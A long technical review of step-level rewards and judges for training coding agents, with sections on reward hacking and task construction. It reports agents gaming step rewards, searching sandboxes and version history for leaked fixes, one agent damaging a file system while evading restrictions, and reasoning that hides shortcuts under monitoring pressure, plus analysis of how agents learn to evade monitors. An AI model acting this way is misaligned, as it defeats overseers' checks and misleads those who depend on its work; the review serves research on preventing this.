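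Yao, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with CER on 250 SWE-bench tasks and tested it on 200 others, repeating this for three splits of the benchmark. With CER, they stopped every training episode after 40 steps and used no test results. For comparison, they trained the same model with TMax, an existing method that runs episodes to the end and rewards the share of tests passed. A second version of TMax also ran episodes to the end but updated the model only on the first 40 steps.

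| Training | Tasks solved (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5 |
| TMax | 49.7 |
| TMax, updates on the first 40 steps only | 49.8 |
| CER | 51.6 |

CER also used 52.7 percent fewer tokens than TMax over the same number of training steps, counting the judge's tokens. Its episodes were shorter, and it discarded 9.9 percent of groups, compared with 34.3 percent for TMax. In 43.8 percent of CER's groups, all eight attempts would have had the same pass-or-fail result if they had continued, but its rewards differed enough to train on most of these groups. The two versions of TMax did equally well, so CER's gain seems to come from its reward and not from ignoring later steps.

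The token count excludes running and testing the earlier attempts and writing the rubrics. CER also benefited from GPT-5.6 Sol's understanding of the tasks, which TMax didn't have. The 1.9-point lead is small, and the published margins of error cover only randomness in the evaluation, not variation between training runs.

### How closely the scores match the tests

Yao, Zeng and colleagues report that CER's scores agree with the test results on roughly 60 to 65 percent of pairs. During training, the two agreed on 60.9 percent of 21,938 pairs of episodes with different test results, counting ties as errors. Guessing would give 50 percent, so this agreement looks too low for a reward that trained a better agent than the tests did.

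Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because the judge can't see what happens after step 40. Suppose two unfinished episodes have 60 and 40 percent chances of success. The first succeeds while the second fails 36 percent of the time, and the reverse happens 16 percent of the time. A perfect judge would favor the first episode, so it would agree with the tests in only 69 percent of the cases where the results differ. The same randomness makes the test results a noisy reward for the early steps.

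The judge's mistakes do less damage if they are random. Yao, Zeng and colleagues show that averaging over B groups shrinks random errors by a factor of √B. Averaging doesn't reduce a consistent bias, such as a preference for agents that explain themselves confidently. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge's errors are random or consistent.

In one of the three splits, the agent also solved more tasks when the judge saw more of the episode: 48.1 percent after training on only the first 10 steps, 48.3 percent with 20, 49.8 percent with 30 and 52.7 percent with 40. The untrained model solved 44.6 percent and TMax reached 49.7 percent. The agent typically made its first edit at step 22 and first checked an edit at step 28, so in the shorter versions the judge saw mainly searching and reading. That was apparently enough for most of the improvement TMax achieved, though there is only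 one result for each length.

The share of files in the human fix that an agent has opened is a much simpler signal, but it predicts success poorly. When Yao, Zeng and colleagues used it to rank successes above failures, it ranked at most 61 percent of pairs correctly. Failed agents often read the right files too. A judge can in principle take into account what an agent concluded from a file, which SWE-MILE's navigation potential ignores.

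CER's scores can't be used directly as step rewards. When Yao, Zeng and colleagues scored the same 500 episodes at different points, without comparing them in groups, the average rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, even though the episodes' final results were the same throughout. If an agent were rewarded for the change in score after each step, as in potential-based reward shaping, it would earn an average of nearly 0.05 for every ten further steps, whether they helped or not. The 40-step scores avoid this because they compare episodes at the same point, but they give all 40 steps the same credit.

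### Picking the best episode and training on scores

Developers often test a judge by having it choose among finished attempts, because this is much quicker than a training run. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, found that this test can be misleading. Their judges read a complete episode and answer yes or no to whether it solved the task. The score is the probability of "yes" relative to both answers:

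score = P(yes) / ( P(yes) + P(no) )

The training labels are the results of the fail-to-pass tests. Two judges, A and B, improved an agent's results by 4.7 and 4.5 points when they chose its best attempt. But when they were used as rewards for reinforcement learning, A produced steady improvement, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

Choosing the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest, but training uses every attempt's score. Suppose half of 32 attempts succeed, and a judge gives one success the top score and scores the other 31 at random. The top-scoring attempt is always a success, but the scores are almost pure noise as a reward. Shum and colleagues therefore used two further measures. The first, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. This judge's AUC would be 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected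 from random scores. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's.

The second measure is calibration, or whether attempts with a score of 0.7 succeed about 70 percent of the time. Shum and colleagues sorted episodes into ten bins by score and calculated

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of episodes in the bin) × | success rate − average score |

A's error was about a third of B's. They argue that a badly calibrated judge gives training the wrong reward on average. This is consistent with CER's tolerance of scores that are too high, because subtracting the group's average during training cancels only an error that the whole group shares. B overrated some failures and underrated some successes, which changes the advantages.

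The experiment can't show whether AUC or calibration mattered more, because B was worse on both. The judges also had different training data. Each learned from 20,000 episodes, but A's came from several agents and datasets, with two successes for every failure, while B's came from one dataset, with four failures for every success.

Shum and colleagues trained their final judge, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 episodes. They added its score to the test result, so the reward was 1 plus the score for a success and the score alone for an ordinary failure. With this reward, the agent reached 54.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8 percent with the tests alone. This 3-point gain is similar to the gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points in *SWE-TRACE*, which also combines a judge of whole episodes with the tests.

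SWE-RM doesn't score steps, but the difference between using a judge to choose and using it to train should also apply to judges that do. A judge that reliably picks the best of several candidate actions may still be a poor source of step rewards. Each episode could also have dozens of scores instead of one, which gives a consistent bias more chances to affect training.

### Comparing different kinds of steps

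A step reward raises a further problem, because an edit and a file read may not be comparable. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, encountered this with a judge that needed no labels or training for the tasks. It is a general-purpose model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. For each step, they asked whether it made progress towards completing the task, and told the model how the episode had ended. They then standardised the answers within each group of episodes and added them to the usual advantage:

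credit = weight × (probability for the step − average probability) / standard deviation

In the household game ALFWorld, this raised the success rate of a 1.5B model from 66.3 to 90.0 percent. The credit distinguished useful steps from the others even in groups where every attempt failed.

The same formula didn't work for online shopping. The untrained agent often bought the wrong product, so its purchases scored low, while its searches were usually reasonable and scored well. Each judgment could be sensible on its own, but purchases scored below the average step, so training taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues solved this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. The success rate rose to 72.2 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for GRPO.

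A weak coding agent could develop the same habit. If most of its edits are wrong and most of its file reads are reasonable, comparing every step with a shared average would reward reading and penalise editing. Comparing edits only with other edits would prevent this, and the final result would then determine how much the agent should read. Fan and colleagues suggest checking the average score for each kind of action before training starts. They didn't test the method on code, where judging progress may require understanding a bug.

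### New agents and new harnesses

A trained judge learns from the episodes of particular agents, and its scores may be less reliable for other agents. The OpenHands Critic, for example, learned from a fixed set of software engineering episodes to predict, at any point in an episode, whether it will succeed. It uses temporal-difference learning, which trains each prediction to match the next one, and the final prediction to match the test results. It can score an unfinished episode without running continuations. In principle, the change in its prediction from before a step to after it could serve as that step's reward.

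Yao, Zeng and colleagues tested the critic and SWE-RM on two newer agents in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved when each method chose from eight candidates.

| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6 | 64.5 |
| OpenHands Critic, first 40 steps | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| SWE-RM, complete episodes | 61.6 | 67.6 |
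| CER, 40 steps | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| Best possible choice | 76.2 | 78.6 |

The critic did no better than chance. SWE-RM added about three points, but in Shum and colleagues' own tests it added 10.4 points for one agent by choosing among 32 attempts. It was trained mainly on output from Qwen3-Coder models in other harnesses, and it trailed CER's best result by more on Nemotron than on Qwen. Yao, Zeng and colleagues see this as consistent with a change of agent and harness. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the agent from that of the harness, and CER also had the advantage of branching from promising unfinished episodes during its search.

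One remedy is to train the judge on more varied episodes. When Shum and colleagues mixed episodes from the agent under test with some from Claude Sonnet 4, the judge's AUC for one agent was 0.804, compared with 0.785 and 0.778 when it was trained on only one of the sources. For a stronger agent, the mixture also improved AUC but made the judge slightly worse at choosing among attempts.

Yao, Zeng and colleagues instead write new criteria for each task and compare the candidates side by side. This version of CER retrieves notes on how earlier judgments went wrong, and those notes also depend on the agent. Notes from Qwen's episodes improved Nemotron's results by one or two points, but notes from the weaker Nemotron lowered Qwen's by five to seven. Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder because the agent changes throughout training. CER's rubrics ranked fewer pairs correctly during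 training than on the old attempts used to build them, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. A judge may therefore need new labels or rubrics as the agent improves.

### The cost of judging

The time and compute a judge needs vary widely with what it does. Fan and colleagues' yes-or-no model scored 128 episodes in about ten seconds for $0.12, and took up less than 2 percent of the training time. DataPRM used an average of 21,456 tokens and 24.7 seconds per judgment. That is over four times as long as the agent timed by Cui and colleagues took to write an action. Judging a 47-step episode at that rate would take about a million tokens. Qiu and colleagues reduced the effective time to 3.3 seconds per judgment by running many judgments in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

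Coding episodes are also long. With a context window of 32,000 tokens, Shum and colleagues could score only 12.5 percent of their episodes, and they needed 128,000 tokens to score nearly all of them. A model that judges each step would have to process much of that history repeatedly, unless it can reuse its earlier computation or work from a summary. CER limits computation by making only one judgment per training episode, but it doesn't assign separate credit to each step.

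## How step rewards are gamed

Step rewards let an agent earn reward without finishing the task. If they are much easier to get than the final reward, training may teach the agent to collect them instead of fixing the bug it was given. Earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking. The clearest experiment on reward hacking in coding agents used very simple step rewards.

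### Small rewards that add up

In August 2025, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to repair bugs in at most 15 steps per episode. The model had first learned to imitate about 3,000 episodes by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The final reward depended on how the episode ended:

- 10 if the agent submitted a patch that passed the tests
- 0 if it submitted a patch that failed them
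- −1 if it submitted without changing any files
- −2 if it never submitted

Each step could earn up to 0.4 more. It earned 0.1 for a correctly formatted action and another 0.1 if the tool call ran without an error. It also earned 0.2 for choosing the shell, the editor or the submit tool, or 0.1 for choosing web search.

One version of the training added up all these rewards. In the other, called Gated Reward Accumulation (G-RA), the step rewards counted only if the agent had submitted a patch that changed something. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified episodes in which the agent submitted, and the percentage in which it changed the code and then submitted.

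| Training updates | Added: submitted | Added: changed and submitted | Gated: submitted | Gated: changed and submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6 | 19.6 | 47.6 | 19.6 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 6.6 | 67.0 | 23.8 |
| 50 | 12.4 | 4.6 | 79.0 | 22.2 |
| 75 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 93.8 | 22.4 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 80.6 | 17.2 |

When the rewards were added, the agent almost stopped submitting, even though its total reward kept rising. It typically ran one text search after another until it had no steps left. In one episode, it used many steps looking for a file whose location was already in the bug report. In another, it was working in a Linux sandbox but tried to open a Windows path copied from the reporter's error message.

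The gate prevented this collapse, but it didn't produce an agent that could repair software. The model solved 0.2 percent of the tasks, or one in 500, both before training and at every checkpoint of the gated run. The experiment therefore provides evidence about stable training but almost none about skill. The 93.8 percent submission rate is also less impressive than it looks, because only 22.4 percent of episodes at that checkpoint included a change to the code. In about 71 percent, the agent submitted the repository unchanged, up from 28 percent before training. Making an empty submission is much easier to learn than fixing a bug, and it reduces the penalty from 2 points to 1.

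### Why the agent stopped submitting

The rewards explain most of the collapse. Suppose every step earns the full 0.4. An agent that searches for 15 steps and never submits gets 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4, while one that submits a wrong patch at step 8 gets 8 × 0.4 + 0 = 3.2. The agent's instructions included a penalty for not finishing within 15 steps, but the seven extra searches earned 2.8, which was more than the penalty of 2.

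A successful repair at step 8 would have earned 13.2, far more than either. But if the agent's patches are correct with probability p, submitting at step 8 earns 3.2 + 10p on average, which exceeds 4 only if p is above 8 percent. The trained model's rate was 0.2 percent. DeepSeek-V3 solved 16.4 percent of the same tasks with the same tools, so these rewards might not have stopped it from submitting. They would still have encouraged padding, since one more well-formed step adds the same expected reward as raising the chance of a correct repair by 4 percentage points.

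The highest-scoring strategy for an agent that can't fix anything is to search for 14 steps and submit a trivial change at the last one, for a total reward of 6. Training didn't produce this behavior. Submitting ends the episode and stops further step rewards, so training made submission less likely at every step, including the last.

### Repairs and what they leave open

The next table applies several repairs to the same rewards. Every step earns the full amount unless the rule says otherwise.

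| Rule for step rewards | Never submits (15 steps) | Empty submission (step 8) | Wrong patch (step 8) | Wrong patch (step 15) | Correct patch (step 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Added | 4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6 | 13.2 |
| Gated on a non-empty patch | −2 | −1 | 3.2 | 6 | 13.2 |
| Gated on a correct patch | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 13.2 |
| First three steps only | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 11.2 |
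| A tenth of the size | −1.4 | −0.68 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 10.32 |

The gate that Sun and colleagues used removes the reward for never submitting. But an agent can still get a reward of 6 by editing a comment, filling the remaining steps with harmless commands and submitting at the end. A stricter gate, which gives step rewards only if the patch is correct, prevents this. It also removes the signal from failed episodes, which is the main reason to reward steps. When Sun and colleagues compared thresholds, submissions and code changes rose more slowly with the strict gate than with one that only required the agent to submit. The strict gate also still rewards padding in successful episodes. A correct patch at step 15 gets a reward of 16, so if every attempt in a group succeeds, training favours the slowest.

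Capping the credit for repeated behaviour limits how much an agent can collect. SWE-MILE gives navigation credit only once for opening a relevant file. In the example, capping the rewarded steps at three puts all five outcomes in a sensible order, and a long search earns no more than a short one. But the cap doesn't make the rewarded behaviour more useful, and an agent can still collect the full step credit by running three pointless commands.

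Smaller weights have a similar effect, but how small they must be depends on the length of the episode. At 0.04 per step, never submitting is a poor choice when the limit is 15 steps. With the 500 steps that Ye and colleagues allow, an agent that never submits would earn 500 × 0.04 − 2 = 18, more than it would earn for a quick and correct repair.

Normalisation can also undo the effect of a small weight. Suppose four attempts all end in a wrong patch and have total rewards of 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it gives the last attempt an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. The last attempt only ran one more command, but it gets the same advantage as if it alone had solved the task. Sun and colleagues used this form of GRPO, which may have contributed to the collapse. Cui and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so their small credits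 stay small.

Another fix is to reward changes in a potential, as SWE-MILE does. This removes the incentive to break working code and then repair it for the reward. Suppose that after step 5 of the eight-step example, the agent undoes its edit and then makes it again. If the system rewarded every increase in the test score and ignored decreases, the agent would earn 0.075 each time it made the edit, and it could repeat this indefinitely. If the system rewards changes in a potential, the agent earns 0.075 for the first edit, loses 0.075 for undoing it and earns 0.075 for redoing it, so undoing and redoing the edit adds nothing to its total.

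SWE-MILE's backward credit weakens this slightly. If the agent undoes the edit at step 6 and restores it at step 16, the steps in between get some of the credit for restoring it, and the episode's total credit rises by about 0.05. But the step that breaks the code gets about −0.07, so training should still discourage it.

A larger problem is that a potential is only as good as its measure of progress. An agent that raises the test score with an edit tailored to the tested inputs keeps the credit. None of these repairs can distinguish that edit from a real fix, because both produce the same test results. The training system has to use evidence other than test results to tell them apart.

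### What passing tests don't show

A verifier checks the state of the repository, not how the agent produced it. When an agent is asked to fix an old bug in a public project, the correct patch already exists somewhere. If the agent finds that patch and copies it, its work passes every test, even thorough, well-designed ones.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested how often current models look for such a copy. The experiment used 20 difficult tasks from the Linux kernel, the video library FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Eight models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, Xiaomi and MiniMax attempted each task three times, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the baseline. The agents could read the code and propose a solution but not change any files. Gui blocked the network and removed all later versions of the code from the sandbox, so there was no answer to find.

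At least one of the eight models looked anyway on 18 of the 20 tasks. Gui sorts this behaviour by severity, from looking for later versions of the project, to digging through the version-control system's internal storage, to searching the rest of the machine. The paper doesn't give a rate per attempt, but it lists which models did what on each task. Each model attempted the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks three times. The number of these tasks on which a model showed such behaviour at least once ranged from one for Kimi K2.7 Code to nine for each of two MiniMax models.

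These counts probably include some innocent behaviour. Gui accepts that inspecting the installed packages is ordinary engineering on one FFmpeg task, which was to fix a fault in the build system. That was also the only task on which Claude Opus 4.8 did anything on the list, and the only one of these ten on which Kimi K2.7 Code did. On other tasks, listing the installed libraries counts as the most severe kind of attempt, although a programmer might do it for good reasons. The models' written reasoning is stronger evidence. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in its copy of the project.

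Models usually began with an honest attempt and searched for a copy of the fix when they got stuck. According to Gui, these searches were rare on easy problems. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash searched for a copy, failed to find one, and then worked out a solution from the code. A final test would have given this run the same reward as one in which the model had never searched.

Gui concludes that the behaviour is a shortcut the models learned from training environments that contained the answer. This would explain why they search even when a search can't succeed. But Gui didn't train any models or examine their training environments, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. The study also left out OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen models for technical reasons.

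Gui also reviews audits on public benchmarks that found shortcut attempts in most runs of several open models. In one of these audits, the coding-tool company Cursor reported that most of one leading model's successful repairs came from retrieving the existing fix. The model's score fell substantially once Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web. The newest models may behave better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, which is consistent with the result for Claude Opus 4.8.

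Developers have also seen the behaviour in production. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek trains its agents. Agents searched the platform's files and communication channels for leftover answers, and looked outside the sandbox for existing implementations of what they were supposed to write. When DeepSeek restricted access to some files, one agent tried to get around the restriction and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down. The report doesn't say how often this kind of thing happened. It concludes that checks on the final output "cannot reliably establish" that an agent solved the task as intended, and treats access controls as only a partial remedy.

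More frequent test runs don't help here, and precise credit could make the problem worse. If an agent finds the complete fix and pastes it in, SWE-MILE gives 0.2 for the edit and 0.036 in backward credit for the search just before it, about as much as reproducing the bug received in the honest episode. A method based on the chance of success would give the search more credit. If finding the answer raised that chance from 50 to 99 percent, the search would get 0.49, nearly five times as much as the best step in the honest episode. An outcome reward would spread the credit over every step, so the agent would learn the shortcut more slowly.

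### Checking what the agent does

A training system can also check the agent's conduct, for example by penalising certain commands or having a model read the transcript for forbidden behaviour. SWE-MILE does a little of this by deducting 0.25 for an attempt to modify protected tests. Checking conduct makes it possible to penalise a search for leaked answers even if the search finds nothing.

A fixed list of forbidden commands will also flag honest work, as the build-system task shows. A model that reads the transcript can take the task into account, but it will miss some violations. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives of an agent that is rewarded for completing its mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. Training favours breaking a rule if doing so still brings more reward on average after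 penalties.

Suppose a shortcut raises the chance of success from 30 to 90 percent, and success earns a reward of 1. The shortcut adds 0.6 to the expected reward. If the monitor catches half of all violations and the penalty is 1, the expected penalty is only 0.5, so the agent still gains by taking the shortcut. Doubling the penalty raises the expected penalty to 1, which is more than the shortcut adds. But the agent can respond by becoming harder to catch. If the monitor then detects only one violation in five, the expected penalty falls to 0.4 and the agent gains from the shortcut again.

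More training can therefore make an agent less safe, because it gets better at avoiding the monitor. Baum adds that separate training to follow safety rules may not be enough, since an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may follow the rules only in one of them. A better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive to avoid it. This argument is about what reward optimisation favours, not how far a particular model follows the incentive. There is some evidence that models respond to such considerations. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends causally on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and whether it gets points for partial success. The belief about partial success is relevant here because many step rewards give points for it.

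### Checking what the agent writes

Most current agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this text often mentions a shortcut before the agent takes it, so it is a convenient place to look for reward hacking. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes such reasoning as a great help to safety researchers but sometimes incomplete. The reasoning may become less complete if training penalises what it contains.

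A safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), estimates the size of this effect. In a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google analyses an existing training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the course of training:

- words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning
- features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common
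- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. If shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the features associated with them, the number the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning was still of some use, but it was a less reliable guide than before. Detecting that decline required checking the solutions themselves.

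This was a small run that wasn't part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden, removing the direct pressure. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the start, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

This result matters for models that judge steps, because a judge that reads the agent's reasoning when scoring a step puts the same kind of pressure on that reasoning, even if nobody intends it. If the judge marks down a step because the agent wrote that it would try a shortcut, the agent can raise its score by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Developers can reduce this pressure by showing the judge only the commands, their output and the code changes. They then lose part of the benefit of using a judge, since an agent that has understood a bug but not yet edited anything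 may show its understanding only in its reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning from the judge doesn't make the reasoning fully reliable either. Baum argues that reward optimisation can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward doesn't evaluate reasoning at all. If a model reasons its way into a shortcut and gets a higher reward as a result, training makes both the reasoning and the shortcut more likely.

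### Is process supervision safer?

Some researchers see process supervision as a safety measure. *MONA* (2025) argues for this with a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that addresses plans spanning several steps. Suppose an agent weakens a shared checking function at step 3, which lets a wrong solution pass at step 20. An outcome reward reinforces both steps. Over many episodes, the agent could learn to prepare such exploits early, even if nobody who looked at step 3 alone would understand its purpose.

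MONA prevents later success from reinforcing earlier steps. Training optimises each step only for

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate, made when the agent acts, of how much the action improves its future prospects. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off later, such as reading a file before editing it, because the overseer approves of them. But it has no reason to learn an opaque preparation for a later exploit. The preparation earns no approval, and the reward at step 20 doesn't flow back to step 3.

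An agent can still exploit a single step by finding an action that the overseer overrates or that earns an undeserved immediate reward. *MONA* describes this as trading multi-step reward hacking for the single-step kind, which is easier to address. For example, shortening the horizon wouldn't have stopped the agent that ran one search after another, because each search earned its 0.4 immediately. But an overseer who saw the tenth search for the same term could easily have refused to approve it.

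Most step rewards for coding agents don't have this structure. SWE-MILE scores the immediate effect of an edit, but it adds backward credit from later steps and the advantage from the final result, which is usually much larger. If step 3 makes a later exploit possible, the final reward still reinforces step 3. The method checks outcomes more often than ordinary training does, but its safety depends on the tests in the same way. Its closest equivalent to approval is the navigation credit, which rewards opening a file because the designers decided beforehand that this was useful.

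Estimates based on the chance of success are even further from MONA. They are meant to give high scores to early steps that make success more likely, and these include steps that prepare an exploit. By the usual standard of credit assignment, a high score for such a step is correct, so more accurate estimates lead training to reinforce the preparation more reliably.

A model that judges steps can serve as MONA's overseer only if its scores don't depend on how the episode turned out. Fan and colleagues gave their judge the final result before asking about each step. Yao, Zeng and colleagues fitted their rubrics to the test results of earlier attempts. If some of those successful attempts used an exploit, the rubrics may reward the steps that led to it. A judge trained only to predict test results has the same weakness, because its training doesn't teach it to distinguish honest ways of passing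 from dishonest ones.

Dropping SWE-MILE's backward credit and final reward, and having an overseer approve searches and reads, could bring it closer to MONA. This version would probably repair fewer bugs, at least at first, because removing backward credit alone lowered SWE-MILE's scores and the agent would also lose any useful strategies its overseer failed to recognise. An edit tailored to the tests would still earn its full immediate reward. The overseer would have to notice the tailoring by reading the change, which is at least a smaller task than understanding a plan spread over 47 steps.

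## Where the tests and task environments come from

Nearly all the methods described so far depend on hidden tests, so the quality of the task limits the quality of the step reward.

### What one task consists of

A task starts from a repository at a fixed commit, which is one saved version of the project. The libraries and compilers it needs must already be installed, usually in a container image. A container image is a file from which a training system can start any number of identical sandboxes. The task also has a description for the agent, hidden tests and a reference solution. To check that the task works, the builder confirms that the tests fail on the starting code and pass once the reference solution is applied.

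*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks written by experts. Each task description is a ticket by the task's author, with a short preamble that gives the repository's location, the memory limit, and a warning that hidden tests will grade the work. The agent's commands run without administrator rights, so the agent can't read the reference solution or grader, which are in a directory that only the administrator account can open.

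Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, which describes a large combined set of tasks, notes that the images of one public dataset, R2E-Gym, contain the grading tests in readable form. This is harmless if the files are added only for evaluation, but during training the agent could open them. Prime Intellect therefore removes such files and restores them for scoring.

### Mining past changes

The older way to produce tasks is to search the history of public projects, as SWE-bench did. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) automated this search across 20 programming languages, starting from pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub.

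| Filter | Pull requests left | Share of previous row (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 | – |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 29 |
| Refers to a reported issue | 805,598 | 9 |
| Comes from a suitable repository | 583,809 | 72 |
| Runs, with at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7 |
| Has a clear description | 33,049 | 80 |
| Gives the same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97 |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. Of the 583,809 that the pipeline tried to run, 5.5 percent survived.

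Installing the repositories is a major obstacle. A coding agent inspected each repository, tried to install it and run its tests, and revised its script after each error. With one attempt per repository, it succeeded on only about 20 percent. More attempts would help, since the best configuration's success rate in a trial on 103 repositories rose from 27.1 percent with one attempt to 62.7 percent with ten. Calling the model for all 21,692 repositories cost roughly $1,900, and building the containers took about 26,400 hours of machine time.

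For compiled languages, the agent also had to add a command that rebuilds the program after each patch, because otherwise the tests would run the old version. A probe in the middle of an episode needs the same command, or the edit will appear to have had no effect.

Three language models then rated each issue, and the pipeline kept only those that all three rated clear enough to implement. This filter is rather weak. The prompt that Badertdinov and colleagues chose caught only 10 percent of the issues that human labelers considered underspecified. Requiring all three models to approve should catch more, but many vague tasks probably remain.

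The team therefore also labelled tasks with known problems, such as tests that expect a name the description never mentions. The labels seem useful, because Gemini 3 Flash solved 34 percent of a sample of clean tasks within three attempts but only 4 percent of a sample of flagged tasks with similar languages and sizes.

### Building tasks from working code

Mining can only find work recorded as an issue or a pull request, but CodeMidas, the pipeline of Ye and colleagues, needs only source code. An agent finds a working feature that users can call from outside, removes its core implementation, and adjusts the remaining code into a sensible starting point. It then writes a description of the missing behaviour. The removed code becomes the reference solution.

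To create the tests, an agent runs the original code on chosen inputs and records the results. A second pass looks for assertions that demand more than the description does. For example, if the description requires a certain type of error, the test may check the type but not the wording of the message. The pipeline discards a task if a test depends on a private name and no check of visible behaviour can replace it. However, if the original code has a bug, the recorded result may turn that bug into a requirement.

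Next, the pipeline deletes compiled files and cached copies that could reveal the removed code, and runs the tests in six new containers. The two with the starting code must fail, and the four with the reference solution must pass. Three more filters use agents:

- One agent searches the environment for leftovers of the solution, and a reviewer rejects the task if they would let an agent skip the work.
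- A coding agent attempts the task four times, and a reviewer compares each test verdict with its own reading of the code.
- A strong model's attempts must include both successes and failures, as described earlier.

The result is 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 languages. The median reference solution adds or deletes 142 lines, compared with 34 modified lines in SWE-rebench V2, so these tasks leave more room for measurable intermediate progress. The earlier comparison with 8,000 unfiltered tasks suggests that the filters are worth the effort, but the difference on SWE-bench Pro was only 0.6 points. The comparison also removed all the filters at once, so it can't show which ones mattered.

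### The size of public collections

In July 2026, Prime Intellect combined 23 collections with about 365,000 tasks. Only about 198,000 of these are software engineering tasks, while 137,600 are web searches and 28,600 are command-line tasks. The largest software collection, SWE-smith, supplies 83,519 tasks by a third method, which inserts bugs into working code and keeps the tests that catch them.

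Many public tasks don't work as published. For several collections, Prime Intellect ran the tests with and without the reference solution, and retried failures up to ten times to tell flaky tests from broken ones.

| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks after | Kept (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99 |
| SWE-Lego (real issues) | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98 |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85 |
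| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20 |

The last figure overstates the problem, because Prime Intellect dropped whole languages when their images were broken. But Badertdinov and colleagues had already checked all 32,079 tasks, so a task that works on its builder's machines may fail on someone else's. The headline total includes every task in SWE-rebench V2.

### Wrong patches that pass

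Running the reference solution proves that the tests accept one correct program and reject one incomplete one. It is little evidence that the tests will correctly judge the thousands of other patches that agents will write during training.

Estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study that found 7.8 percent across three systems on SWE-bench Verified and another that found 12.75 percent for an older agent. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote tests for code that the existing suites didn't reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to expose those too. The stronger suites rejected 19.78 percent of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

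Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn against combining such rates, because each comes from a different sample of patches and a different way of judging correctness. They also point out that extra tests can reject valid alternative patches, so some of the 19.78 percent may be correct repairs. But even the lowest estimate matters for training, because an agent that makes many attempts has more chances to find an incorrect patch that passes a weak test suite, and training then makes such patches more common.

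### Correct patches that fail

The opposite error, rejecting a correct solution, is harder to find when building a task, because the reference solution always passes its own tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, and in 18.8 percent they checked for additional features.

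One task, from the code checker pylint, is to make type hints appear in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers one bug but the tests cover three, and agents often fixed the described bug and still failed.

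OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks are perfect, the 82 tasks it found faulty are 16 percent of all 500, well above the earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

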